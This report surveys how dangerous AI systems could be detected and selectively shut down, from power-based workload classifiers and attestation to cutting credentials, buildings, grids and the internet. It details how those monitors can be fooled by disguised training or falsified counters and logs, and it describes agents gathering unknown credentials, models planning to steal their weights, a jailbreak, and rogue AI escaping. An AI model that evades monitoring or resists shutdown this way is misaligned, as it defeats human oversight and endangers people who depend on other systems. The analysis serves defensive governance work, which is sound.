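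At one byte per weight, the large model takes 21,000 times as much memory as the classifier. A machine with only 50 megabytes in use can't be running a trillion-weight model at any useful speed, so operators could use memory records alone to show that many small systems aren't running one. High memory use is weaker evidence, because weather simulations and video rendering can also fill a chip's memory, and some serving software reserves most of the memory in advance whatever the size of the model. Low memory use doesn't rule out an agent program, which needs no AI chip because it calls a model running elsewhere.

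The gap closes as models shrink. At half a byte per weight, the distilled student needs 4 GB, which fits in the memory of a laptop's graphics chip. An operator can also split a large model across seven buildings, with two chips in each, so that no building stands out. This slows the model because the processing for each token has to pass through all seven buildings, but a patient operator could accept that.

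Investigators may not know what size to look for, since developers often keep the number of weights secret. Nikolic (2026), in *Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization*, estimates a model's minimum size from how well it continues famous texts. *Wave*, a research system, checks claims about a model's minimum or maximum size against detailed performance counters on the chip. According to Rahman and Tajdari, it identifies inference workloads with 87–93% accuracy, but collecting the counters makes the job take 13 to 54 times as long. A cloud provider could use Wave for spot checks but not for continuous monitoring.

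### Recognizing training from outside

Most experiments on recognizing workloads try to detect training, which leaves a trace because it does more than inference. Both run a forward pass through the model, but training also runs a backward pass, which takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass, and then updates the weights. Training uses roughly three times as much energy as inference for the same amount of text.

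Rahman and Tajdari recorded nine counters once a second, including power, temperature and memory use, during 1,404 runs on nine types of Nvidia chip. Their classifier was right 98.2% of the time about whether a chip was training a model, and it wrongly flagged 3.06% of other work as training. It also worked well on chip types that were not in its training data. They then used full knowledge of an earlier version of the classifier to design ways of disguising training, such as placing four seconds of it across the boundary between two five-second measurement windows. Accuracy fell to between 43% and 87% on disguises of this kind that were new to the classifier. The larger weakness is that software under the operator's control reads the counters, so a dishonest operator could report false values.

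An external sensor avoids that problem. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 chip and made 930 five-second recordings of 17 language models and 25 other kinds of work. Their classifier separated training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy on models it had not been trained on. Disguising training slowed it by 28% to 69%, and one disguise, which mixed small weight updates into ordinary inference, evaded the classifier in 12% to 52% of cases. Adding a rule that detects the brief dip in power during each update brought detection back to at least 98%.

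Both classifiers need examples of forbidden work, but the monitor in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) was built from permitted work alone. Kimpson recorded one chip's supply current during that work, fitted a model to the recordings, and raised an alarm whenever the current departed from them. On the test day the monitor caught all 188 episodes of hidden training, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. Nearly all of those hours were idle time, so the false-alarm rate for a busy chip is much less certain.

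The method fails badly if training gets into the reference recordings. Kimpson set the alarm threshold so that 5% of the permitted recordings would exceed it. When he added 18 windows of training to 340 permitted ones, training made up 5% of the set and the threshold rose into the range of the training scores. The monitor then missed every window of the best-hidden training run, and its output didn't show the failure. Inspectors would have to watch the reference recordings being made and regularly test the monitor with disguised training of their own.

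A single power meter for a whole data center would be much easier to install than a probe on every chip. Training on many chips alternates between computing and exchanging results about once a second, which gives the building's power draw a rhythm. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes a program that follows this rhythm as it drifts. The program found at least 96% of undisguised training runs with a 1% false-alarm rate. All of the power data was simulated, so the result still needs testing in a real data center.

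### Two models that both run inference

A selective shutdown usually targets a model that has already finished training. By then, a dangerous coding agent and a harmless support bot are both running inference, so a detector for training would flag neither.

None of the four experiments above tried to tell one language model's inference from another's. Kimpson's monitor might flag a change of model, because it flags anything unfamiliar, but he used a single model with 168 million weights and didn't test a swap. Telling some models apart may be possible, because in earlier laboratory work that Kimpson, Baker and Graham cite, observers worked out a model's architecture from the magnetic field around a chip. But many models share an architecture. A dangerous fine-tuned copy of an open model does the same arithmetic as the original with slightly different numbers, so the two would look almost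 identical from outside.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that the boundary between training and inference may also stop being a reliable basis for rules as models do more of their work at inference time and the two kinds of computation become more alike.

Measuring how much computation a machine does, without asking what kind, has limits of its own. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, model a chip's power as

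P = r × F + P₀,

where F is the number of operations per second, r is the energy per operation and P₀ is the power for everything else. A meter measures only P. The operator can lower r by using a simpler number format, for example, and spend the saved energy on hidden work. On Nvidia A100 chips, their worst-case estimate was that a meter could not rule out hidden work equal to 116% of the machine's declared capacity. (The figure can exceed 100% because hidden work may use a faster format than declared work.) A schedule that they constructed hid at least 41%. If inspectors could rerun the declared work and restrict how the machine operates, the limit fell to 5.9%. Power readings are therefore a useful check on an operator's account of its work, but a poor substitute for one.

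### Proving which model is running

Attestation requires the operator to prove which model is running. In the design described in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026), an enclave computes a hash of the model's weights when it starts up. A hash is a short code that changes if any part of the file changes, so anyone who knows the expected hash can check that exactly this model produced an answer, without seeing the weights. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) reports on a commercial version in Microsoft's Azure cloud, which has a public policy specifying the approved versions of the model, its software and its standing instructions.

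Hashes work much better for a list of permitted models than for a list of forbidden ones. Changing a single weight of a forbidden model gives it a new hash, so a search for the old hash misses it. A hospital's scan classifier keeps the same known hash until the manufacturer updates it, so a shutdown order could exempt every workload with a hash on the permitted list and stop the rest. That would also stop harmless systems that nobody had registered in time. A matching hash only identifies the model, and a registered model could still be misaligned.

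Several proposals would extend attestation from single services to whole data centers:

- *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes certificates in which the operator declares, when it loads a job, whether the job is training or inference and where in memory the weights are.
- *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) would add a secure processor to each chip to issue receipts for the data the chip processed and what it did with them.
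- *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) would put taps on every data cable leaving a building and store hashes of the traffic, so that an auditor could later demand the original data and check it.

Most of this hardware isn't ready. In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) put hardware-enabled monitoring in their lowest readiness category, for methods without working prototypes. Mathematical proofs that a given model produced a given answer would remove the need to trust the chip, but they require a lot of extra computation. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) surveys hardware designs for speeding up these proofs and finds only three that report a test on machine learning, all with convolutional networks, an older type of model common in image recognition. It estimates that a 7-billion-weight language model performs about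 10¹³ multiplications to read 2,048 tokens, a scale at which proof systems are largely untested.

Inspectors could do some of the checking without new chips. In a review for MIRI, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) conclude that physical access to data centers can often replace missing technology. One option is compute accounting, in which the data center keeps a register of what each chip did, inspectors rerun a sample of the recorded jobs at a facility both sides trust, and the operator shows that too few chip-hours remain for a forbidden project. Another is to limit the bandwidth between groups of, say, 128 chips, so that text can get in and out but the much larger data flows of distributed training cannot.

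These methods help less with models already in use. A bandwidth limit is meant to let inference through, and unexplained chip-hours that are too few for a large training run could be enough to run a dangerous model. Scher and Thiergart consider it difficult to monitor all inference because inspectors would have to know about every copy. They suggest keeping the weights from leaving a data center and monitoring that center closely. Inspectors would then have to search a few known buildings instead of the whole cloud, provided the security was in place before the emergency and the developer had never published the weights.

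### Tracing an agent to its operator

Hardware measurements can't separate two customers in the same batch, so responders who want to stop one agent have to identify its account. Chan and colleagues propose agent IDs for this. An ID would belong to one instance and could carry information such as which tools the agent may use. A separate step, identity binding, would link the instance to a person or company that can be held responsible for it, as a license plate links a car to its owner. A trusted intermediary could hold the link, so it need not be public.

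*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) likewise recommends lasting IDs that distinguish individual instances, even when they run the same model. If one of a company's 200 identical purchasing agents started placing strange orders, the company could use that agent's ID to stop it alone. If the IDs identified only the model or the company, it would have to stop all 200.

Chan and colleagues acknowledge that IDs are useful only if the services that agents deal with recognize them, and that many existing accounts can be traced only to a pseudonym. The most dangerous agents are also the least likely to carry an accurate ID.

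Chocron and colleagues describe a way to trace an agent to the account behind it. An outsider can see what the agent does, and the model's developer can see which accounts use the model, but neither can match the agent to an account alone. This is why OpenAI and Hugging Face had to link separate investigations after the July break-in. In the scheme, an authorized body places a distinctive string, such as an invented return number, in a message or web page that the agent is about to read. The agent program passes the text to the model, so the string appears in the developer's log next to an account. The authorized body then asks the developer to search a short period of the log for the string.

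An operator who expects this can use software to rewrite all incoming text before the model sees it. For such cases, Chocron and colleagues hide the signal in the text's meaning, for example in an unusual combination of topic and tone that the agent needs to do its task. Removing the signal makes the agent perform worse. In their tests, the simple strings identified the account almost perfectly when the operator did nothing to evade them, and the signals based on meaning withstood rewriting. The method requires a hosted model and an honest developer with logs, so it does not cover agents whose operators run the weights themselves. It also requires an authority that already knows which developers to ask.

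### Twenty dangerous workloads in ten thousand

Even an accurate test makes many mistakes when dangerous systems are rare. Suppose a cloud provider runs 10,000 workloads, 20 of them dangerous, and has a test that catches 95% of dangerous workloads and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. The test finds 19 and misses 1. It also flags about 100 of the 9,980 harmless workloads. The probability that a flagged workload is dangerous is

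19 ÷ (19 + 99.8) ≈ 16%.

Five out of six flagged workloads are therefore harmless, even though the test seems excellent. The 3.06% false-positive rate from Rahman and Tajdari's experiment would produce about 305 false alarms and lower the probability that a flagged workload is dangerous to 6%.

Under the stopping rule from the first section, a 16% chance that a system is dangerous justifies stopping it if leaving a dangerous system running would do more than about six times as much damage as stopping a harmless one. That would easily justify stopping a support bot, because losing a harmless one does little damage. A person should check the software that assigns ambulances before it is stopped. The 119 flagged workloads are few enough to check by hand if the emergency allows a day or two.

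A second, equally accurate test helps if its errors are independent of the first test's. If the provider stops only workloads that both tests flag, false alarms fall from 100 to about 1, but the expected number of misses rises from 1 to about 2. If it stops everything that either test flags, it will probably miss none but will stop about 200 harmless workloads. Real tests are unlikely to be fully independent. For example, two detectors that look for the power dip of a weight update would both miss a model that is only running inference.

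Missing one workload matters little if the 20 are separate problems, for example if 20 criminals each use a model to write fraudulent messages. Stopping 19 of them removes about 95% of the harm, and investigators can look for the last one later. The miss matters much more if the remaining workload can copy itself, because it needs only 4.3 doublings to replace all 20. It also matters more if that workload holds the weights that the others lost, because an accomplice could use them to restart the others, or if it could cause a disaster with a single action, as an agent with access to a power company's control system might.

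In those cases the test should be judged by its probability of catching every dangerous system, not by its average detection rate. If it catches each of the 20 independently with a probability of 95%, it has a 36% chance (0.95²⁰) of catching them all. Raising that chance to 95% would require a detection rate of 99.74% for each one. If the 20 are copies of the same model disguised in the same way, they will tend to be caught or missed together. The test might then find all 20 in most emergencies and none in a few, and nobody would know in advance which to expect.

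Repeating the test reduces misses due to chance. In the simulation by Kimpson, Baker and Graham, the best disguise hid training in up to 73% of five-minute observations, but a full day of monitoring caught at least 87% of the runs. Repetition doesn't help against a system that the test can't recognize at all. If one such system could undo the shutdown, the provider would have to stop everything it can't positively identify. If that were a tenth of its workloads, it would shut down about 1,000 systems to be sure of stopping 20.

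## Where can a system be cut off without stopping its neighbours?

Once responders have found a dangerous system, they have to choose where to cut it off. In the hospital example, cancelling the scheduling agent's password affects far fewer systems than shutting down its model or cutting the power.

Two papers from October 2026 describe where someone can intervene. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) lists six sites: the model, the interfaces through which the agent program reaches tools and services, the server that runs the program, the servers that run the model, the chips beneath them, and the power supply. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), a white paper from Brown University, sets out six escalating steps, from monitoring, which cuts nothing off, to disconnection from the power grid.

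The table combines the two lists and fills some gaps between them. It is ordered roughly from the most precise cut to the least. Site numbers come from Perez and rung numbers from Colgan and colleagues. The speeds are rough estimates for an operator who is prepared and willing to act.

| Layer | Who acts | Speed | What else stops | What may keep running |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credentials and tools (site 2, rung 2) | Business using the agent, or the service it logs in to | Minutes | Programs that share the credential | The agent program, using other tools or unknown credentials |
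| Agent program (site 3) | Business or its cloud provider | Minutes | Other tasks of the same program | The model, and requests already sent |
| Model endpoint (sites 1 and 4, rung 3) | Developer or host of the model | Minutes to hours | Every product that calls the model | The agent program, using another model, and copies of the weights elsewhere |
| Job or virtual machine | Cloud provider | Seconds to minutes | Everything inside the same job | A copy that the scheduler restarts elsewhere |
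| Chip (site 5) | Chip maker or regulator, if the chip has an off switch | Depends on the design | Every job on the chip | The same model on other chips |
| Server or rack | Data center staff | Minutes | Every customer on those machines | Copies in other racks |
| Building (site 6, rung 4) | Data center operator | Minutes to hours, longer with a court order | Every customer in the building | Copies in other buildings |
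| Network (rung 5) | Internet carriers, exchanges, data center operators | Hours to days | Every service that needs the connection | The model inside the building, and any link that responders missed |
| Grid (site 6, rung 6) | Utility, grid operator or government | Minutes once someone has authority | Anyone on the same supply without backup power | The data center, on its own generators |

### Credentials and tools

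The scheduling agent might hold a password for the appointment database, a token for sending text messages and a key for calling the model. To cut it off, an administrator disables each credential in the system that issued it, ends any open sessions and watches the logs for refused attempts. Companies do the same when an employee leaves or a key leaks, so this is ordinary software work as long as the list of credentials is complete. Access doesn't always end immediately, because some services accept a token until it expires without checking with the issuer that it is still valid. An agent with a one-hour token may therefore keep its access for up to an hour.

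The side effects depend on how the hospital set up its accounts. If the billing program uses the same database password as the agent, billing stops too. Giving every program its own credentials prevents this, and it takes little work if the hospital does it before the emergency.

A credential that nobody knows about is the bigger problem. Colgan and colleagues write that agents have already acquired and used credentials and accounts unknown to their operators. If the hospital suspected that an agent had done this, it might have to reset every account, including the scan reader's, so the shutdown would no longer be selective.

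Even when the list is complete, the agent program is still running. Perez points out that a program that loses one tool may try again, use a different tool or send the task through another channel. A scheduling agent that loses access to the database could email the receptionists, asking them to move the appointments.

### The agent program and the model

Stopping a model doesn't stop the program that calls it. The program reaches the model through a network address and a key, and developers often give it a list of backup models. When the frontier model stops responding, the program receives an error and may send the same request to the next model on the list within seconds. The program still has its credentials, instructions and record of unfinished tasks, so it can carry on with the backup model.

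The hospital may want that, provided the replacement is sound. But the new model may continue the same behavior if the fault was in the program's instructions or the old model left harmful notes in the task record.

If responders stop only the program, the model remains available to everyone else who calls it, and someone can restart the program on another server. To be sure of stopping the agent, responders have to deal with both the program and the model.

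The order of the shutdown also matters. If responders revoke the credentials first, the program can't make new changes in the hospital's systems, whichever model it calls. They can then stop the program, clear its queue, and decide whether the model has to stop for everyone. If they stop the model first, instructions it has already issued may still take effect. Perez surveyed forty laws, standards and company policies on AI and found none that specifies an order for shutdown. Neither the AI Kill Switch Act nor SB 1047 specifies one.

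A badly timed cut can also do damage. If the hospital cuts off the agent after it has deleted a patient's old appointment but before it has booked the new one, the patient has neither. Databases can prevent this by treating the two changes as one transaction, which either completes or has no effect, but someone has to design the agent to work that way. The European Union's AI Act requires high-risk systems to have a stop procedure that halts them "in a safe state", but, as Perez notes, the Act doesn't define a safe state or explain how to reach one.

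The model's developer can cut off a system fairly precisely by suspending one account, and may soon do so without a human decision. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) reports that OpenAI is aiming for "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues". An automatic suspension could take seconds, which would help against a fast-moving agent, but nobody would have a chance to notice beforehand that the account belongs to a hospital. Accounts with important users would therefore need a label that the software checks first.

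In some incidents the best place to cut is the link between agents. During the July break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI's test agents exchanged messages through a shared store of software components that they were supposed to read but not change. Perez treats this channel as another place to interrupt a system, beyond the six he lists. Closing it would have cut the agents off from each other without stopping the model for anyone else, but other programs that needed the store would also have lost access to it.

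Perez used two language models to classify 1,213 reported incidents of AI harm. In 35 incidents involving highly autonomous systems, a stop was possible in principle, but 30 lacked a technical means of stopping the system and five lacked the legal authority. This suggests that the precise cuts in the table often don't exist yet. However, 23 of the 30 technical gaps involved vehicles or robots, and only six involved software agents, whose credentials are usually easier to revoke. Perez also warns that the classification of autonomy was among the least reliable in his data.

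### Jobs on shared machines

A cloud provider can stop a single job without revoking the agent's credentials or stopping the model's other copies. Many jobs run in virtual machines, which are simulated computers that let several customers share one real machine. The provider can delete one virtual machine and leave the rest running. It also has to delete the standing instruction that created the job, because schedulers restart failed jobs automatically, often on a different machine. If the job serves a frontier model to many customers in one batch, deleting it cuts all of them off from that copy.

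The best evidence that operators can control large AI clusters this finely comes from two trials that tested whether data centers could use less electricity when the power grid was under strain. Both used Emerald Conductor, a program from Emerald AI, whose employees led the work.

Colangelo, Coskun and colleagues (2025), in *Turning AI Data Centers into Grid-Interactive Assets*, tested a program that reduces a data center's power use by slowing or pausing jobs. They ran it on 256 Nvidia chips in an Oracle data center in Phoenix. Each job had a label stating whether it could tolerate a slowdown of 0%, 10%, 25% or 50% over several hours. The program could lower a chip's power limit, give a job fewer chips, or pause the job after saving its progress. When the team re-enacted a 2020 power emergency in California, the program reduced the cluster's power use by 15% and then by a further 10%. Every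 job stayed within its limit across 33 experiments with 212 jobs. In one mix of jobs, six of the 32 machines ran inference that allowed no slowdown, so the program could reduce power only on the other 26.

Williams, Colangelo and colleagues (2026), in *Power-Flexible AI Data Centers*, got faster power reductions from 96 newer chips in London. Over five days, the British grid company National Grid and the research institute EPRI sent 22 requests, some without warning. The program did not know in advance when jobs would start or finish. In a simulated sudden loss of power generation, it cut the cluster's power use by about 30% within 40 seconds. In other tests, it cut power use by 40% in about a minute, and critical jobs still met their performance guarantees.

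These results show that one part of a cluster can slow down or pause while the rest keeps working. They depended on labeled jobs, working control software and a willing operator, and an emergency could remove any of these.

The labels would need to change even if everyone cooperated, because they recorded how much delay a customer would accept. In Phoenix, the strictest label went to real-time services, so the program would have protected a dangerous agent that was talking to customers. A selective shutdown would need labels that identify the underlying model and state what depends on the job. Someone other than the customer would have to check them, since every customer would otherwise have a reason to label its own work as critical.

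The control software is another weak point. In Phoenix, it relied on a management process on each machine to carry out its commands. A system that had taken over the machine could ignore the commands and report false readings. The London team checked its measurements with separate meters on the racks. Such meters could reveal a machine that failed to slow down, but someone would still have to cut it off by other means.

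Neither trial tested whether an operator could permanently stop one chosen model. Lowering a chip's power limit only slows the model, which might be little help against an agent that needs a few seconds to do damage. Pausing a training job saves its weights so that the job can resume, which leaves a copy of the suspect model on disk. The trials are therefore good evidence that an operator can act on some jobs and spare others, but weak evidence that an operator could contain a system that resists.

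The London paper also describes a way to protect functions that should keep running before a larger shutdown. In a separate American test, Williams and colleagues moved 10% of the live requests to a model from a cluster in Virginia to one in Illinois. If officials had to close the Virginia building, its operator could first redirect requests for the hospital's scan reader to Illinois. But a service that automatically sends requests to the nearest working copy would also redirect requests for the dangerous model, which could defeat the shutdown. The operator would have to remove that model from the routing list before closing anything.

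### Off switches on chips

Some researchers want an off switch in the chip, so that a government would not have to rely on the company running the chip. Perez cites two designs. In 2024, Aarne, Fist and Withers proposed a security module that would tie the chip's operation to a license key that needs periodic renewal. In 2025, Petrie and Aarne described a chip whose firmware, the basic software built into a device, would need occasional authorization from the manufacturer or a regulator. In both designs, whoever grants approval would stop a chip by withholding the next one. This works even after losing contact with the chip, which is useful when an operator hides it.

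The length of the license sets the speed. If licenses last L hours and their renewal times are evenly spread, the chips stop on average

L ÷ 2 hours

after the authority stops renewing them, and the last one stops after L hours. With a 30-day license, the average delay is 15 days, which is too slow for most emergencies. With a one-hour license it is half an hour, but then a fault that takes the licensing service down for an hour stops every chip that depends on it, including the one that runs the hospital's scan reader. A faster off switch is therefore more likely to stop harmless systems by accident. Spared functions could have longer licenses, but only if they run on their own chips and nobody can move the dangerous model onto those chips.

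A chip license is also imprecise. It applies to the hardware, so withholding it stops every job on the chip. The operator could move the dangerous model to other licensed chips unless the authority withheld those licenses as well. The method doesn't work on chips built without the switch. Perez found no law in force that provides for stopping AI at the chip level. Export controls restrict who may buy chips but don't govern what happens while the chips are running.

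Ordinary power switches on servers and racks are available now, and they can be precise when a large model is split across many chips. If staff switch off one server that holds a part, the whole copy usually stops answering until the serving software loads the missing part elsewhere. If staff also prevent the reload, they could stop the model quickly with little damage to other customers. A small model that fits on one chip doesn't depend on several servers in this way, and switching off its server also cuts power to its neighbours there.

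### Whole buildings

If staff can't tell which machines are running the dangerous AI, they can shut down the whole building. The side effects depend mainly on what else is inside. MIRI researchers advise housing AI chips in separate buildings from other computing, so that officials could close an AI facility without taking down unrelated databases, websites or payment systems. Officials could also act on weaker evidence, because the shutdown would do less harm.

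The advice would only partly protect the hospital. Its appointment database would be safe in an ordinary data center, but the scan reader uses AI chips and might be in the same building as the frontier model. To protect the scan reader too, small registered models would need their own buildings. Companies would then lose some of the flexibility that makes cloud computing cheap, because they could no longer fill idle chips with whatever job comes next.

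Many existing buildings are mixed, such as colocation data centers, where companies rent space, power and network connections from one operator. Colgan and colleagues set their scenario in one, and chose the kind of emergency in which a power cut would be most useful. A mid-sized firm licenses a frontier model, adapts it for commercial hacking and runs it as an agent on leased machines. Over several weeks the agent breaks into a few hundred organizations, including utilities and hospital systems, and creates new credentials for itself. It also gives the firm false logs, so the firm's monitoring shows nothing wrong.

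The more precise cuts fail in this scenario. Nobody has a complete list of the agent's credentials. The developer licensed the model but doesn't control the adapted copy or the machines running it, so it can't shut the agent down. The data center operator could switch off the leased machines, but it may be unwilling or unreachable, or the agent may have compromised its systems. A court order could overcome a refusal, but getting one takes time.

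Colgan and colleagues add that these failures are not independent when the system is an adversary. A capable system could deceive the developer, falsify the monitoring and interfere with the computers that would carry out the order. Suppose there are four ways to cut off a system and each fails one time in five. If the failures are independent, all four fail together once in 625 emergencies (0.2⁴ = 0.0016). If the system can cause all four failures itself in one emergency out of twenty, they fail together in at least 5% of emergencies, or at least thirty times as often. Several off switches help much less if they all rely on the same staff, logs or login system.

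### Power and network cuts

Colgan and colleagues conclude in their white paper that neither federal nor state officials in the United States could quickly and lawfully cut off an escaped AI system's electricity. They identify five ways such an order could fail, including trouble locating the hardware, backup power, and uncertainty about the law and the institutions that would carry it out.

A finished model is harder to locate than one in training. Running a model takes far less computing than training it, so a system could run at many sites smaller and less visible than the one where it was trained. A utility can disconnect a site once it has the address, but it can't search for the model itself. If the evidence only narrows the location to a city, the choice is between cutting power to a large area and waiting for better information.

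Cutting grid power to a whole district could black out homes and small clinics while a dangerous system in a data center kept running. Data centers typically have batteries that take over immediately and generators that start soon afterwards. Colgan and colleagues report two recent events in which on-site backup kept data centers running after they lost their grid connection. To stop the data center, someone would also have to disable its generators and batteries or wait for the fuel to run out. Disabling them normally requires the cooperation of people on the site, who could switch off the dangerous system directly instead. Perez points out that a sudden loss of power may also corrupt the logs that investigators need.

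The legal delay comes from the same gap. If private firms don't act voluntarily, Colgan and colleagues think the realistic option is to go through the courts, and that cutting grid power would be a weak backstop at best. They object that current proposals settle who should decide to stop a system but neglect how anyone would carry out the decision. Perez similarly found that no law he surveyed provides for stopping a system at the servers, the chips or the power supply. The AI Kill Switch Act would not fill this gap, because its orders go to the company that provides the model.

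Colgan and colleagues consider only US authority, and they assume that the system cannot quickly re-establish itself elsewhere. They accept that a shutdown is unlikely to work if the system can move faster than officials can find it and issue an order.

Disconnecting the building from the internet doesn't require shutting down the generators, and it preserves the machines for investigators. The model can keep running, but it can't send instructions to the outside world. Disconnection still stops the other customers' online services, and the hospital can no longer send scans to the building. A data center may have connections through several carriers, exchanges and private lines, and the agent could still send instructions through a single missed connection. Colgan and colleagues say the legal powers to force all these parties to act are ill-suited, untested or both.

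Carriers could drop the dangerous system's traffic and let the scan reader's through if the data center operator has assigned the two systems separate network addresses. The block would fail if the dangerous system could send its traffic through a neighbor's connection.

### The whole internet

The broadest measures are for a system that has already spread around the world. Vermeer (2025), in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, a paper for RAND, assessed options that the United States might be able to use alone and at short notice. He considered three ways to shut down the internet:

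- **Routing.** Large networks tell one another which addresses they can reach. If all the biggest carriers withdrew these announcements at once, nearly the whole internet would become unreachable. The government would need simultaneous control of most of these carriers, many of them outside the United States.
- **Names.** The domain name system turns a name such as a hospital's web address into the number that computers use. Twelve organizations run its root servers, nine of them based in the United States. If all the root servers went down, stored copies of their records would keep most lookups working for about a day.
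- **Physical connections.** Staff could disconnect cables at the exchanges where networks meet. There are more than a thousand exchanges and more than 600 active or planned undersea cables. Disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchanges and important groups of cables would probably disrupt most traffic, but private links and satellites would remain.

None of these methods can separate a dangerous system from harmless ones, and some would hurt people more than the target. Most people can't reach a website without its name, but Vermeer notes that a capable AI could store the numerical addresses and bypass the name system. It might also find new routes through networks it controls, while hospitals, banks and emergency services waited for normal routes to be restored. An internet shutdown would at best contain the system, and people would still have to remove it without using the internet.

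An electromagnetic pulse is even less selective. A nuclear weapon detonated in space produces a burst of energy that induces high voltages in wires and can destroy electronics on the ground. Vermeer estimates that one detonation would produce a strong field over about 100,000 square kilometers. Covering the contiguous United States would take roughly 50 to 100 detonations, and covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150. Other nuclear powers could mistake the detonations for the start of a war.

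An electromagnetic pulse would probably damage the wrong equipment. Power lines are especially exposed because long wires pick up more energy than short ones, while a windowless building with metal siding weakens the field inside about tenfold. The pulse could wreck the power grid and leave a well-shielded data center running on its generators. Vermeer thinks it extremely unlikely that all the conditions for using a pulse sensibly would hold. He suggests that if authorities can identify the targets, cutting power to a cluster of data centers or a region would probably be better.

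The only global option that is at all selective is software that hunts the dangerous system. Vermeer discusses a "hunter/killer" AI that would break into infected machines and remove the rogue system, which could in principle leave every other program running. He calls this speculative, because the hunter might need as much independence as its target and could itself escape control. Another proposal, "digital vermin", would spread through computers and use up the processing power that the rogue AI needs. The scan reader needs processing power too, so on a machine it shared with the rogue AI, digital vermin would be no more selective than switching the machine off.

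### From one building to many

Vermeer told Hall that a local cutoff is "technically trivial", which suggests that a system in a known building is easy to stop. MIRI's researchers rely on a similar idea when they propose keeping dangerous weights in a few monitored data centers. Gruetzemacher, however, expects larger incidents to involve many agents or sites, and predicts that the jump from a single data center to broader restrictions will be "significantly discontinuous".

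Unplugging a single data center is technically trivial, but it can still be hard because the company loses revenue. In *Can we just pull the plug?*, another page of the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares say that when companies observed models planning to steal their own weights, they found reasons to dismiss each incident, for example that the model was too incompetent to succeed. The legal obstacles that Colgan and colleagues describe also apply to a single building. Shutting down even one data center therefore depends on someone who is willing to act or whom a court can compel quickly.

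Gruetzemacher's jump also depends on who controls the copies. A frontier model normally runs in many data centers, and Axios notes that there is "no single plug to pull" for systems spread over many computers. But if one developer runs all the copies, it can close the endpoint in every building by software, without restricting the network or the power supply. The number of buildings then makes little difference. The hospital loses its scheduling agent, while the scan reader next to each copy keeps running.

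His argument is much stronger once copies have left the developer's control. Responders then need to find each machine, persuade or compel its operator, and make sure no other copy exists. Gruetzemacher warns that broad measures against data centers and networks also work only if the system depends on infrastructure authorities can reach, and a sophisticated system might have moved to consumer devices. Officials who can't rule out another copy will be under pressure to cut off a whole region or network.

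Even then, there are intermediate steps. Gruetzemacher's Class 1 can be limited to particular clusters or networks, and he notes that a partial network cut can still disrupt the system. If an escaped model needs fourteen large chips per copy, responders could restrict the clusters that have them and leave smaller machines alone. That wouldn't work for a model that fits on a laptop. The jump is most likely for small models and for models whose weights are already public, because so many machines could be running them.

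## What happened when frontier AI was switched off in 2026?

The best-documented shutdowns of frontier AI in 2026 were all done in software. Companies disabled models, paused training runs and revoked credentials on systems they already controlled, while leaving the power and networks on. The year therefore provides good evidence about shutdowns of this kind, but almost none about shutting down whole buildings or grids.

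### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On Tuesday, June 9, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of the same underlying model. Fable 5 was for the public and had strong safeguards, including classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that check each exchange and block requests that look like hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to a small number of partners for defensive cybersecurity.

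At 5:21 pm Eastern Time on June 12, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department. The letter ordered the company to suspend all access to both models by any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The government had learned that Amazon researchers had found a jailbreak, a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards. The order took effect immediately. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

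CEPA, a transatlantic policy think tank, reports that Anthropic complained of getting a 90-minute ultimatum. It is unclear when the 90 minutes began, and at least one user kept access for longer than that. Willison (2026), a programmer, ran a script that sent Fable 5 a greeting about once a minute. The last reply came just before 9:58 pm, and the next attempt failed at 9:59, 4 hours and 38 minutes after the letter arrived.

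He saw an error message with instructions to use Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable Anthropic model. Anthropic had announced that all its other models would stay available. If the hospital's scheduling agent had been running on Fable 5, it would have stopped booking appointments that evening unless its program had a backup model. The scan reader and the ventilators would have kept working.

Access came back in stages. On June 26 the government approved Mythos 5 for a set of US organizations, and on June 30 it lifted the controls on both models. Fable 5 returned worldwide on Anthropic's own services on July 1 and was due to follow on Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud platforms. Willison and other public users had been without access for more than 18 days. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) describes the outcome as a fragile truce.

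### Selecting by model, user and request

Every request names the model it is for, so Anthropic could easily withdraw the two models by refusing requests for them. It could not block only foreigners this way, because nothing in a request shows the user's citizenship. An API key identifies the account that pays, and one hospital's key may serve staff and patients of many nationalities. Blocking foreign internet addresses would not have worked either, because the order covered foreigners living in the United States and did not cover Americans abroad.

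Providers could prepare for such an order by checking passports when people open accounts. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a guide to the order by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, tells companies to evaluate whether they need controls of this kind. But checking the account holder's passport would not identify everyone who uses a hospital's shared key, and all users would have to prove their nationality for an order that might never come.

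The government may not have wanted to select users by nationality. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* argues that officials were trying to block Fable 5 for everyone and used export law knowing that Anthropic could comply only by withdrawing the model. The article cites an unnamed official who wanted the model locked down until the government had hardened its own security. If so, the order achieved its purpose. One unnamed official is thin evidence of motive, but Anthropic could not have separated its users by nationality that evening, whatever officials wanted.

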